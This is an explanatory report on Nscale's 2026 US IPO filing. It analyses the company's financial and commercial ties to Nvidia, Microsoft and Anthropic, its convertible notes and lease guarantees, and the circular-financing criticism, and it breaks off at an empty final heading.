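# Nscale's ties to Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic in its 2026 IPO filing

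## Nscale and what its IPO filing discloses

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the artificial intelligence (AI) chips inside them. In 2026 it sought to list on the New York Stock Exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before a US IPO, Nscale has to file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The core of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the company's accounts, contracts, owners and risks for potential investors. Nscale published its S-1 on 18 September 2026 (the September filing) and amended it on 12 November (the November amendment).

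The filing shows that Nscale depends on only a few companies. Nvidia designs the chips Nscale uses, owns shares in Nscale and lends it money. Two customers, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic, account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's signed contracts.

### What a neocloud sells and pays for

Cloud companies own computers in large data centres and rent out their use. The biggest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers and rent out almost every kind of computing, from storage to databases to AI. Neoclouds such as Nscale mainly rent out GPUs, the kind of chip on which most AI models are trained and run. Nscale's GPUs come from Nvidia. Khanna, in *Nvidia-Backed Data-Center Firm Nscale Valued at $14.6 Billion in Latest Funding Round*, describes Nscale as owning and operating the data centres, the GPUs and the software that runs on them.

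Wang and Vinn of Reuters attribute the growing importance of the neocloud model to demand for AI computing that outpaces what the hyperscalers can supply. A hyperscaler can therefore be both a competitor and a customer of a neocloud, as Microsoft is for Nscale. The best-known neocloud, the American company CoreWeave, went public in March 2025 at a valuation of about $23 billion, and by early 2026 its market value was $46 billion to $48 billion.

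A neocloud has to secure a site and a power supply, put up the building and buy the chips before a customer pays for a full month of service. The customer then pays over several years, while the chips lose value as newer ones reach the market. Few companies can cover the upfront costs from their own cash, so neoclouds borrow, and a long contract with a rich customer is the best thing they can show a lender.

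Nscale's own debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million at the end of June 2026, then grew fortyfold to $5.5 billion by 30 September, according to Dina (2026) in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*.

### From Arkon Energy to a $14.6 billion valuation

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne. Crypto miners run computers around the clock to earn digital currency, so they need sites with plenty of cheap electricity, as do AI data centres. The founder, Josh Payne, once worked in coal mining, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. In 2024 Arkon spun out the AI business, which took the name Nscale that May.

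In September 2025 Nscale (2025) announced a $1.1 billion funding round led by the Norwegian investment group Aker. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a $2 billion round, led by Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries, at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Financial firms such as Citadel and Jane Street took part in the March round, as did Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and Lenovo, which sell equipment to data centres. Nvidia, Dell and Nokia had also invested in September. Sheryl Sandberg, formerly chief operating officer of Meta, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, joined Nscale's board with the March round.

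Nscale Limited, the company selling the shares, was registered only in December 2025. A reorganisation in May 2026 made it the parent of both the main Nscale business and Arkon Energy, the old miner, so the public would be buying shares in a group that includes Arkon (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*).

### Revenue, losses and chips

Nscale measures its order book by total contract value, which is the value of its signed customer contracts over their full term, not revenue or cash received. A six-year, $6 billion contract would add $6 billion to the total on the day it was signed. Nscale would earn revenue from it only as it delivered the service, perhaps $1 billion a year once the chips were running, and would earn none if it never built the data centre.

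Nscale divides the total into "active" contracts, which it already serves, and "contracted" ones, which are signed but not yet served. Of the $103.4 billion that Nscale reported as of 31 August, only about $2.6 billion was active, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Nscale uses the same two labels for its GPUs.

| Measure | Figure | Version of the filing |
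|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $33.0 million | September |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $140.6 million | September |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $307.5 million (preliminary) | November |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | $1.02 billion | September |
| Net loss, first nine months of 2026 | $1.69 billion (preliminary) | November |
| GPUs running | about 25,000 | September |
| GPUs active and contracted | about 461,000 | September |

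In the third quarter alone, Nscale had about $167 million of revenue, more than in the first half, and lost roughly $670 million. These figures come from subtracting the first-half results from the nine-month results, which Nscale warns could still change.

Nscale's revenue does not yet cover the direct cost of providing its service. In the first half of 2026, that cost was $189.6 million and revenue was $140.6 million, according to the accounts that Rijo reproduces. The cost figure excludes depreciation, the yearly loss in value of chips and buildings. In 2024, when the company was tiny, revenue of $19.1 million exceeded direct costs of $12.8 million. Some of the 2026 shortfall may be the ordinary cost of opening sites before customers move in, but direct costs explain only a small part of the company's $1.02 billion loss.

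The 461,000 GPUs most likely include the 25,000 already running, since Nscale describes the larger figure as "active and contracted" chips, just as the $103.4 billion includes the $2.6 billion. In August, The Next Web reported about 25,000 chips running and nearly 289,000 "active or contracted", which fits this reading. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) instead treats the 461,000 as additional to the 25,000. The difference matters little in practice, because Nscale was running about one in twenty of the chips it had promised on either reading.

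Nscale told investors that it might have annual revenue of about $18.1 billion and adjusted earnings of about $13.6 billion once it has built everything, The Next Web (2026) reported in September. Nscale called these figures illustrative rather than formal guidance. The revenue figure is about 27 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### The filing's history and the postponed listing

US rules let a company submit a draft S-1 to the SEC confidentially if it publishes the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors in formal meetings. Nscale submitted its first draft on 17 February 2026 and revised drafts in May, June and August, then published the filing in September. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley lead the banks handling the sale.

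The September filing left blank the number of shares on offer and the expected price range. That is normal for a first public version, because companies usually fill these in shortly before they market the shares. The November amendment still left them blank, as EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) noted. All figures for the listing's proceeds and Nscale's valuation therefore come from press reports. 智通财经's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO 拟募资最高30亿美元 Anthropic豪掷450亿美元锁定算力* (2026) put the proceeds at up to about $3 billion. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* cited reports of a $35 billion valuation.

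In October Microsoft cancelled a data centre project in the United Kingdom. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) linked the cancellation to doubts about the listing. On 10 November the Telegraph reported that executives were considering a delay until 2027, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Nscale still filed its amendment two days later.

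By early December, Nscale looked set to delay its IPO. People familiar with the plans said it was now considering the first quarter of 2027, most likely March, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). The date could still change, and could even move earlier. As of 4 December, there was no report that Nscale had withdrawn the filing.

Price seems to be a large part of the trouble. Management had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, only 10% to 30% more than Nscale was worth in March. Shares in CoreWeave and in Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, had fallen sharply in November, so investors could buy into the same kind of business for less.

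A delay would make it harder for Nscale to raise money. The company needs at least $30 billion of debt and equity for the Anthropic campus alone, and a stock market listing would make it easier both to borrow and to sell shares. Nscale had previously stated that its existing resources would last at least 12 months, but it changed that statement in November and now expects to need more funding in the coming year.

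The valuation also matters to existing investors. In September Nscale agreed to more than $3 billion of financing through convertible loan notes, a form of debt that in this case turns into shares when the IPO is completed. Holders get the shares at a discount to the IPO price. If the discount were 20% and the IPO price $10, a holder owed $100 would receive 12.5 shares at $8 each, worth $125 at the IPO price. With a 10% discount, the holder's shares would be worth about $111.

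The discount on Nscale's notes starts in double digits, narrows as the company's valuation rises and stops changing at $30 billion, according to The Next Web. At the valuation investors have suggested, noteholders would get a bigger discount than at the one management wanted, leaving other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The notes remain debt until an IPO happens.

### Why a prospectus names large customers and related parties

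A prospectus is a sales document, but US securities law lets people who buy shares in the offering sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in it. This gives Nscale a strong reason to disclose awkward facts that it could leave out of a press release.

Many of those facts appear in the "risk factors" section, which lists what could harm the company or its investors. Lawyers write these sections broadly, partly to protect against later lawsuits, so the inclusion of a risk is little evidence of how likely it is. Risk factors are more informative when they give names, sums and contract terms, though some are clear without them. In the November amendment, as Dina reported, Nscale warned that it will need more money to run the business and keep growing.

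Disclosure rules cover customer concentration, the share of revenue or contract value that comes from a few buyers. Accounting standards require a company to report any single customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and the SEC requires a company to describe its dependence on particular customers where this is material. These rules exist because a company that gets half its revenue from one buyer can lose half its business if that buyer leaves, and investors cannot see this risk from the revenue total.

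The 10% test can miss important customers of a company like Nscale because it measures only revenue already earned. A customer whose data centre has not been built yet pays little or nothing, so it can fall outside the test however large its contract. For such customers, an investor has to look at contract value.

The SEC also requires companies to disclose dealings with related parties, including directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of the company's voting shares. Companies must generally describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a related party has a material interest. Unconnected companies usually bargain hard with each other, but a supplier that owns part of its customer can gain from a deal in ways other than the price. It might lend on easy terms to support its own sales, or charge more than an outsider could, and the accounts alone would not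 reveal either. Nvidia's several roles at Nscale raise these possibilities whether or not its holding meets the SEC's definition, and Nscale describes those roles at length in the filing.

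## Nvidia as shareholder, lender and guarantor

Nvidia has taken part in each of Nscale's main fundraisings since September 2025. It holds non-voting shares, has committed $2 billion to the convertible financing of September 2026, and reportedly guarantees up to $860 million of Nscale's obligations under a lease in Texas. In late October 2026 it was also discussing a larger guarantee for the building where Nscale plans to house Anthropic's capacity.

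### Shares and warrants

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, pledged to invest £500 million (about $680 million) in Nscale a week before its $1.1 billion Series B of September 2025, according to BusinessCloud. Nvidia took part in that round and in the $2 billion Series C of March 2026. Between the two rounds, Nscale raised $433 million from Nvidia and others through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity" (Nscale, 2025). An investor in a SAFE pays at once and receives shares later, usually at the next round that sets a share price, which here was probably the Series C.

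Nscale's announcements name Nvidia as an investor in these rounds but don't give the amount it paid. Aker's investment offers a rough guide to the Series B price. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reports that Aker put in $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, which implies that Nscale was worth about $3.1 billion. At that price, 5% of Nscale would have cost about $150 million, and Huang's £500 million would have bought about 22%.

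Nvidia also received warrants in the Series B, which give it the right to buy shares at a fixed price even if their value rises. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) cites the September filing as showing that the warrants took Nvidia's holding above 5%. 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026) also puts the stake at more than 5%. Neither report gives the exact size of the stake or the warrants' fixed price.

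Nvidia's stake of "more than 5%" could be well above 5%. If Nvidia had invested the whole £500 million at Aker's price, it would own far more than that. It may have spread the money over later, higher-priced rounds, or not invested all of it. A 5% stake was worth $730 million at the March valuation of $14.6 billion, and would be worth $800 million to $950 million at the $16 billion to $19 billion that investors have suggested for the IPO.

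Rijo reports from the September filing that, after the IPO, each ordinary share will carry one vote and Nvidia alone will hold a separate class of non-voting shares. Non-voting shares normally give the same claim on a company's value as ordinary ones. Nscale has never paid a dividend and does not expect to, so Nvidia can profit from its shares only if their price rises. Nvidia probably could not sell straight away, because Nscale expects nearly all its investors to agree not to sell for 180 days after the offering.

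There are several plausible reasons for Nvidia to give up votes:

- **Merger law.** US law requires buyers to notify the antitrust authorities before large purchases of voting shares, but not of non-voting ones.
- **Accounting.** An investor with 20% or more of a company's votes normally has to include its share of that company's profits or losses in its own results, and Nscale is making large losses.
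- **Other customers.** Nvidia sells chips to Nscale's competitors, who may worry less about an investor that cannot vote.

Nvidia made a similar arrangement with SB Energy in September 2026, when it bought non-voting shares at 90% of the IPO price before that company's listing, according to Stanciuc in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (2026).

### The convertible notes of September 2026

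On 15 September 2026, three days before it published its S-1, Nscale agreed to issue $2.1 billion of convertible loan notes to investors. It also agreed to issue Nvidia another $1 billion of either notes or non-voting shares, due to close on 16 November, as 杨 reports. By 25 September the $3.1 billion total had grown to $3.36 billion, according to Stanciuc, with $2.36 billion in the first part and the separate $1 billion from Nvidia. The American hedge fund Third Point led the round, and Apollo, Citadel and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council also took part.

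#### Nvidia's share of the round

The September filing disclosed a $1 billion commitment from Nvidia, but the November amendment listed $2 billion, as Dina noted. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia also bought about $1 billion of the notes in the first part. Stanciuc names Nvidia among the round's investors and describes its November payment as separate. The September filing may have included Nvidia's other $1 billion in the money coming from "investors".

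The talks before the deal fit this explanation. In early September Nscale was seeking about $2 billion from Nvidia and $1.5 billion from a group led by Third Point, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). If Nvidia provided the full $2 billion, the others provided the remaining $1.36 billion of the final $3.36 billion, which was $140 million less than Nscale had sought from them.

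Alternatively, Nvidia might have doubled its commitment after September. That would have taken the round to $4.36 billion unless other investors dropped out, but Dina still describes the total only as more than $3 billion.

Nvidia provides $2 billion, about 60% of the round and twice the share that the September figure suggested. Third Point's role as lead investor is still some evidence that the terms were attractive to an ordinary investor, because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and Third Point has no chips to sell to Nscale. However, Third Point may have joined partly because Nvidia was supplying so much of the money.

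As of 4 December, no report had confirmed that Nvidia paid the $1 billion due on 16 November. Nscale filed its amendment four days before the due date, so it could disclose only the commitment. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the day Nscale filed, and Dina cites reports that investors expected Nvidia to make fewer deals after he left. His departure would not by itself release Nvidia from a signed agreement. 东方财富网's early December report on Nscale's funding problems mentions no missed payment, which is weak evidence that Nvidia paid. If Nvidia did pay, it probably received notes, since there was no IPO price yet at which to issue shares.

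#### What happens at an IPO

At the IPO, Nvidia's notes convert into non-voting shares and the other holders' notes into ordinary shares. The discounted conversion price stops rising once Nscale's valuation reaches $30 billion. Above that level, each note converts into the same number of shares regardless of the IPO price, so the effective discount grows further as the IPO price rises.

The table shows what Nvidia's $2 billion would buy at three valuations. Press reports do not give the exact discount, so the 20% and 10% discounts are illustrative. The calculation leaves out any interest on the notes and any new shares Nscale sells in the IPO.

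| IPO valuation | Discount | Value of Nvidia's new shares | Part of Nscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 20% (assumed) | $2.50 billion | 15.6% |
| $30 billion | 10% (assumed) | $2.22 billion | 7.4% |
| $35 billion | 23% (result of the $30 billion limit) | $2.59 billion | 7.4% |

Converting the notes would therefore give Nvidia about twice as much of the company at a low valuation as at a high one, on top of the shares it already owns. If Nvidia held exactly 5% before the notes converted, it would end up with about 19% of Nscale at a $16 billion valuation and about 12% at $30 billion.

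#### What happens without one

If there is no IPO, the notes remain debt. Such notes usually have a repayment date, and sometimes a fallback price at which holders can take shares instead. The reported terms of Nscale's notes include neither, so it is unclear when Nscale would have to repay them. The full $3.36 billion is about 11 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

The notes are unsecured, so holders have no claim on particular assets. If Nscale went bankrupt, lenders with claims on its chips and buildings would collect from those assets first. Noteholders would share what was left with other unsecured creditors, ahead of shareholders. The notes are therefore safer for Nvidia than the shares it already owns, until they convert into shares.

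### The Ward County lease guarantee

Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $860 million of Nscale's obligations under a lease in Ward County, Texas, according to 金融界. Nvidia pays nothing upfront and would have to pay only if Nscale did not.

No other report has confirmed the $860 million figure, but two points make the guarantee plausible. 金融界's figures for Nscale's revenue, losses and contract value match those that other outlets took from the September filing. The deal would also fit Nvidia's usual practice. 龙 writes in *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商* that Nvidia's earlier support for cloud companies typically covered data centre leases or loans for chips.

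The guarantee most directly protects the landlord. A landlord can typically call on a lease guarantee when the tenant misses rent or another required payment and does not make it up within a set time. The guarantor then pays up to the limit and can try to recover the money from the tenant. Suppose Nscale stopped paying and the landlord lost $1 billion in rent before finding a new tenant. Nvidia would pay $860 million, the guarantee's limit, and the landlord would bear the other $140 million. The reported terms do not specify what triggers Nvidia's guarantee, how long it lasts or whether the limit falls over time.

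A landlord has good reason to ask for Nvidia's guarantee. An AI data centre needs expensive power and cooling equipment that an ordinary tenant would not pay for, and Nscale is a young company with large losses. If the landlord borrows to build, its bank will want to know who will pay the rent if Nscale cannot. The guarantee makes the rent much safer, so the landlord can probably borrow more, or at a lower interest rate.

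The guarantee may also help the lenders financing Nscale's chips at the site. Nscale has arranged a delayed draw term loan of up to $1.85 billion for Ward County, which it can draw in stages as it buys equipment. The loan pays for Nvidia systems, along with networking, storage and cooling, for about 275 megawatts of computing. The borrower is a separate company that Nscale set up for the project.

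These lenders depend on the lease even if Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover them directly. If Nscale lost the building over unpaid rent, the chips inside would stop earning money until someone moved them. Nvidia could keep them running by paying the rent. The loan has an investment-grade rating, meaning a credit rating agency considers default fairly unlikely. Nvidia's guarantee may have contributed to that rating, as may the contract with whoever rents the chips.

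### Talks on a guarantee for the Anthropic building

In October 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a larger guarantee for Monarch, Nscale's planned campus in Mason County, West Virginia. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* first reported the talks, which concerned debt for a 460-megawatt data centre that Anthropic plans to use. The companies had not signed a deal, and no signing had been reported by 4 December.

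This would be a residual value guarantee, which protects lenders if an asset loses value. In a simple version, a guarantor promises that a building will be worth at least $5 billion. If the owner defaults and the building sells for $3.5 billion, the guarantor pays the $1.5 billion difference.

The version under discussion would involve Nvidia more closely. If Nscale missed construction payments, Nvidia would take temporary control of the site and help sell it and rent it out again, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee debt for Nscale’s Anthropic data centre* (2026). 龙 adds that Nvidia would make the missed payments, and that its backing would let Nscale borrow at an investment-grade rating.

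The guarantee would probably exceed $5 billion. This estimate uses an industry rule of thumb that the building for one gigawatt of capacity costs about $12 billion before any chips, which puts a 460-megawatt building at about $5.5 billion. Even a guarantee of the full building cost would cover less than a fifth of the $30 billion or more that Nscale needs for the project.

One investor told The Information that Anthropic's role probably explains Nvidia's interest. Anthropic buys AI chips from several suppliers, and Nscale plans to fill this building with Nvidia chips. The guarantee would therefore help Nvidia secure a large order, even though Nvidia would be making its promise directly to Nscale's lenders.

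### Control and conflicts of interest

Nvidia will not be able to vote its shares on the election of directors or on most other shareholder decisions. There is no report of it having a seat on Nscale's board. 杨 reports that the other investors with more than 5% are Aker, the investment firm Sandton Capital Partners and a trust linked to Josh Payne, Nscale's founder. Their votes will count for more on the decisions where Nvidia cannot vote. If Nvidia owned 15% of the company, for example, an investor with 10% of all the shares would have almost 12% of the votes.

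Nvidia may still be able to block a few decisions. Nscale is an English company, and English law generally requires holders of three-quarters of a class of shares to approve changes to that class's rights, unless the company's own rules provide otherwise. As the only holder of non-voting shares, Nvidia could refuse a change that made them worth less. Nvidia's loan agreement may also restrict Nscale, as loan agreements often do, though no such restrictions appear in the reported terms.

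Nvidia's influence probably comes mostly from Nscale's need for its continued support. Nvidia has provided about $170 billion of investment and credit support to neoclouds and other large customers, according to 龙. Nvidia's $2 billion of convertible financing for Nscale and the reported $860 million guarantee amount to less than 2% of that. Nvidia could afford to stop supporting Nscale, but Nscale would struggle to replace a backer that provided 60% of its last financing, so Nvidia can bargain hard over new deals even without votes.

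Nvidia's interests also differ from those of other shareholders. Suppose Nvidia owned 10% of Nscale and charged it an extra $100 million for chips. Nvidia would gain $100 million and lose only about $10 million through its shares. If Nscale ran short of cash, a lender would usually want it to spend less, while a chip supplier would want it to keep buying. English law generally lets shareholders act in their own interest, so Nvidia would not have to put Nscale first.

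Nscale warns in its filing that, despite their relationship, Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority for chips, better prices or early access to new products, according to Dina's report on the November amendment. Nvidia also supports Nscale's competitors. In October it was discussing investing several hundred million dollars in Firmus, an Australian neocloud. When chips are scarce, Nvidia may have to choose between companies it partly owns.

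Nvidia's lack of votes could also make future conflicts harder for investors to see. The SEC's 5% test for related parties counts only voting shares, so non-voting shares would not by themselves make Nvidia a related party unless it could exchange them for voting shares within 60 days. New York Stock Exchange rules require independent directors to review related-party deals in advance, but they use the SEC's definition. If Nvidia falls outside that definition, Nscale could sign a new loan or guarantee with Nvidia without that review. Nscale would still have to disclose the deal if it were important enough to investors.

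## Nvidia as chip supplier, and the money that returns to it

Nscale buys its GPUs from Nvidia and spends much of the money it raises, including money from Nvidia, on Nvidia's products. Critics call such arrangements circular financing and argue that a supplier can make demand for its products look stronger than it is by funding its customers.

### How far Nscale depends on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia is the only source of GPUs for Nscale's data centres, according to 金融界's report on the September filing. 杨 reports that Nscale admitted in the same filing that it depends heavily on Nvidia, and mentions no other supplier. In a 2025 event profile, however, Nscale listed AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, among its partners.

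Most of the chips Nscale now runs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks*. Nscale has also contracted for about 194,000 chips from the next generation, Rubin, or about 42% of its 461,000 active and contracted GPUs. A customer contract does not show that Nvidia has agreed to deliver the chips by a given date, and no report states how many Nscale has firmly ordered.

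Nvidia sells both generations mainly as complete racks. A GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, wired together to work almost as one large chip. Its successor, the Vera Rubin rack, pairs Rubin GPUs with a new Nvidia processor called Vera. Nscale (2026) announced in August that its Ward County loan would pay for both kinds of system. Anthropic's capacity in West Virginia will use Vera Rubin chips, which should start coming online in late 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

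These commitments make it hard for Nscale to change supplier. It would need the agreement of customers who signed for Nvidia systems, and probably of lenders who agreed to finance them. It might also have to alter the power and cooling in its buildings, and customers would have to adapt their software. Microsoft and Anthropic could change more easily, because both already use other companies' chips elsewhere.

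Nscale buys some of its Nvidia chips through server makers. Dell supplies it with GB300 systems as finished racks of Dell servers. In such a sale, Dell typically buys the chips from Nvidia, assembles and tests the rack, and sells it to the data centre company. Nvidia then records a sale to Dell, so investors cannot find Nscale's purchases in Nvidia's accounts. Dell can also deliver a rack late even if Nvidia ships its chips on time.

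Dell, already a shareholder, also provides Nscale with financing, 金融界 reports. Nvidia is therefore not the only supplier helping Nscale pay for its products.

### No priority for chips, and the cost of a late delivery

Nscale warned in November that Nvidia does not have to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products", Dina reported. Nscale therefore has to compete for chips with companies that buy far more of them, including its customer Microsoft.

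The lack of a price promise matters because Nscale often agrees prices with customers well before the chips arrive. If Nvidia raised its prices in between, Nscale would bear the extra cost unless the customer's contract let it pass that on. Access to new products matters because customers will usually pay more for the newest chips while few companies can offer them.

Nvidia has good reasons not to promise Nscale better treatment. Its other customers would object, and competition authorities might too if a dominant chip maker favoured companies it partly owned. Nvidia could still choose to help Nscale, and its investment gives it some reason to, but Nscale can't require it to.

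At a press event in October, the analyst Nick Patience asked Huang about Europe's energy problems. Patience recalls Huang replying that if a site is delayed, the computing equipment goes somewhere else. This protects Nvidia's sales, but if a site's power is connected late, Nscale could also lose the chips meant for that site and might then have to wait for new ones.

If a customer agreed to pay $6 billion over six years, or about $83 million a month, and the chips arrived three months late, Nscale would go without $250 million of revenue during the delay. It would receive that money later if the six years began when the service did, but lose it if the contract had a fixed end date. Nscale would still have to pay rent and staff, and the customer might be entitled to compensation or allowed to cancel. Anthropic can end its agreement if Nscale misses certain milestones, according to 金融界.

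Nscale's delayed draw loans reduce the cost of a delay, because Nscale borrows only as it buys equipment. A delay costs the most when a single missing part keeps the system from running and Nscale is already paying interest on nearly everything else. Nscale probably could not recover its losses from Nvidia, since suppliers rarely accept liability for a buyer's lost revenue.

### The $1.2 billion capacity agreement

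Nvidia and Nscale also have a $1.2 billion capacity lease, according to 金融界, which does not specify which company is the tenant. It is most likely Nvidia, because 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026) describes Nvidia as Nscale's customer, as well as its supplier and investor, and mentions a large computing lease between them.

证券时报 is not entirely reliable, since it credits Nvidia with the whole $3.1 billion financing of September, most of which was open to other investors. But Nvidia has made similar deals with other neoclouds. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia also reportedly agreed that year to rent back its own chips from Lambda, another American neocloud, for about $1.5 billion. It would be stranger for Nscale to be the tenant, because Nvidia mainly sells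 chips and has little data centre capacity to rent out.

The sum matches a loan of up to $1.2 billion that Nscale arranged for a 40-megawatt site in Madison, North Carolina, but this is probably a coincidence. If Nvidia's rent were the site's only income, $1.2 billion would not cover both the data centre's running costs and the repayment of a fully drawn loan with interest.

If Nvidia is the tenant, its lease makes up only about 1.2% of Nscale's $103.4 billion total contract value. But the lease is worth almost half as much as the contracts that were active at the end of August, which totaled $2.6 billion. Nvidia had not moved in by then. There is no report of when the lease starts, how long it lasts or what Nvidia wants the capacity for. Nvidia might use it for its own research, offer it to its cloud customers, or have promised to take it only if nobody else does.

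As a customer, Nvidia would give Nscale a dependable source of rent to show lenders. Nvidia would also help pay for its own chips, because Nscale could borrow against the lease, buy Nvidia systems with the loan and repay the loan from Nvidia's rent. Nvidia would record the chip sale at the start and the rent as a cost over several years.

US accounting rules limit how much this can inflate Nvidia's reported results. If a company pays a customer more than a fair price for a service, it has to subtract the excess from its revenue. But rent at a fair price counts as an ordinary cost, even if Nvidia would not have rented the capacity from a company that didn't buy its chips.

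### How the money goes round

The circular-financing argument goes as follows:

1. Nvidia invests in Nscale, lends to it or guarantees its payments.
2. With this support, Nscale can borrow more from banks and other lenders.
3. Nscale spends much of the money on Nvidia chips, directly or through companies such as Dell.
4. AI developers sign long contracts to rent the chips. Nvidia has invested in some of these developers too.
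5. Nvidia's sales and Nscale's order book grow, which raises the value of both companies and makes it easier to fund the next round of purchases.

Borrowing makes the amounts much larger. Suppose Nvidia invests $2 billion, and lenders will provide $4 for every $1 that Nscale has from investors. Nscale can then spend $10 billion. If it spends $7 billion of that on Nvidia's products, and Nvidia keeps about 75% of its sales after direct costs, Nvidia makes $5.25 billion. Nvidia could then lose its whole $2 billion investment and still be $3.25 billion better off.

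An ordinary investor has no such cushion, so Nvidia can back projects that others would turn down. But this calculation holds only if Nvidia would not have sold those chips to anyone else. When chips are scarce, a sale to Nscale mostly replaces a sale to another customer, and Nvidia gains little from funding the order. Huang's remark about sending equipment elsewhere suggests that chips were still scarce in October. Critics worry more about what happens when the shortage ends.

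Nvidia might fund neoclouds even during a shortage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips, so Nvidia benefits from having large customers that do not.

The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute* describes a smaller loop within Nscale's business. Nscale agreed to supply at least $3.5 billion of computing to Figure, a humanoid robot maker, and bought a stake in it at the same time. Nvidia has invested in both companies, so some of its money could pass through Nscale to Figure, return to Nscale as payment for computing, and go back to Nvidia for chips.

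### The critics' case and the reply

The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, drew attention to circular AI deals in its 2026 annual report, according to 金融界. AI investments, financings and partnerships involving Nvidia total more than $750 billion, according to the same article. This is far above 龙's figure of $170 billion for Nvidia's support to customers, probably because the larger figure includes other companies' money in the same deals.

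Critics argue that orders paid for with a supplier's money are poor evidence of what customers would buy without it. They also argue that investors value the companies as if all the orders were independent, so a single disappointment could hurt the supplier, the neocloud and their lenders together.

Some analysts compare the deals to the "daisy chains" of the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, 金融界 reports. Savings institutions passed bad loans and overpriced property among themselves to hide their losses, and about a third of them eventually failed. The comparison is a useful warning that linked companies can fail together, but it goes too far in other ways. Interest rates and weak regulation caused much of the damage in the 1980s. Nscale is buying real equipment and has publicly disclosed its main dealings with Nvidia.

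Nvidia answered the criticism in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It argued that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it backed earned most of their money from outside customers. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, has since said that AI developers Nvidia has funded will account for about a quarter of its business next year, according to 金融界. The rest includes sales to neoclouds that Nvidia also funds, such as Nscale.

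#### Who is behind Nscale's orders

Microsoft accounts for about 42% of Nscale's total contract value, and it can pay from its own profits. This is the best evidence that Nvidia has not simply created the demand for Nscale's service. But Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both, so some of Microsoft's demand may depend on Nvidia's money.

Nvidia and companies it backs account for about 48% of Nscale's $103.4 billion order book, if that total includes all three of their agreements. Anthropic's is worth up to $44.6 billion, Figure's at least $3.5 billion and Nvidia's own lease $1.2 billion.

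That does not make 48% of the demand artificial. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Even if Anthropic spent all of that at Nscale, it would cover less than a quarter of the agreement, and Anthropic would have to pay the rest with money from sales and other investors. Figure's contract looks more doubtful because Nscale is funding Figure, the customer that is supposed to pay Nscale.

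#### Who has paid so far

Customers have promised much more than Nvidia has invested, but they have yet to pay most of it. Nscale's revenue from the start of 2024 to September 2026 was about $360 million. Nvidia's $2 billion commitment to the convertible notes alone is more than five times that. Some customers may have paid in advance, which revenue would not show, but Nscale has relied mainly on investors and lenders for funding.

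Nscale has announced close to $7 billion in funding from share sales, the SAFE and the convertible notes. Nvidia's notes make up almost 30% of this. If Nvidia also invested the full £500 million that Huang pledged, its contribution would be close to 40%.

The balance should change if Nscale builds what it has promised. Of the $30 billion or more that the Anthropic project needs, roughly $24.5 billion would be left after building costs. If two-thirds of that went to Nvidia, it would receive around $16 billion, or eight times its $2 billion of notes. Nvidia's investment would then be small compared with Nscale's purchases, as Nvidia's defenders argue, but it could still be important because a small investment can persuade other lenders to provide the rest.

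Outside lenders have shown some willingness to fund Nscale. The Madison and Ward County loans both have investment-grade ratings, but no Nvidia guarantee has been reported for Madison. The Madison loan is therefore better evidence that Nscale can borrow without Nvidia's help, unless Nvidia turns out to be the tenant there.

Customers are also using more of what Nscale builds. Active contracts rose from $2.6 billion at the end of August to about $6.4 billion in the November amendment, according to Dina. That is still only 6% of the new $105.8 billion total, so the increase is little evidence of whether Nscale can finance the rest.

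#### Whether the valuation is inflated

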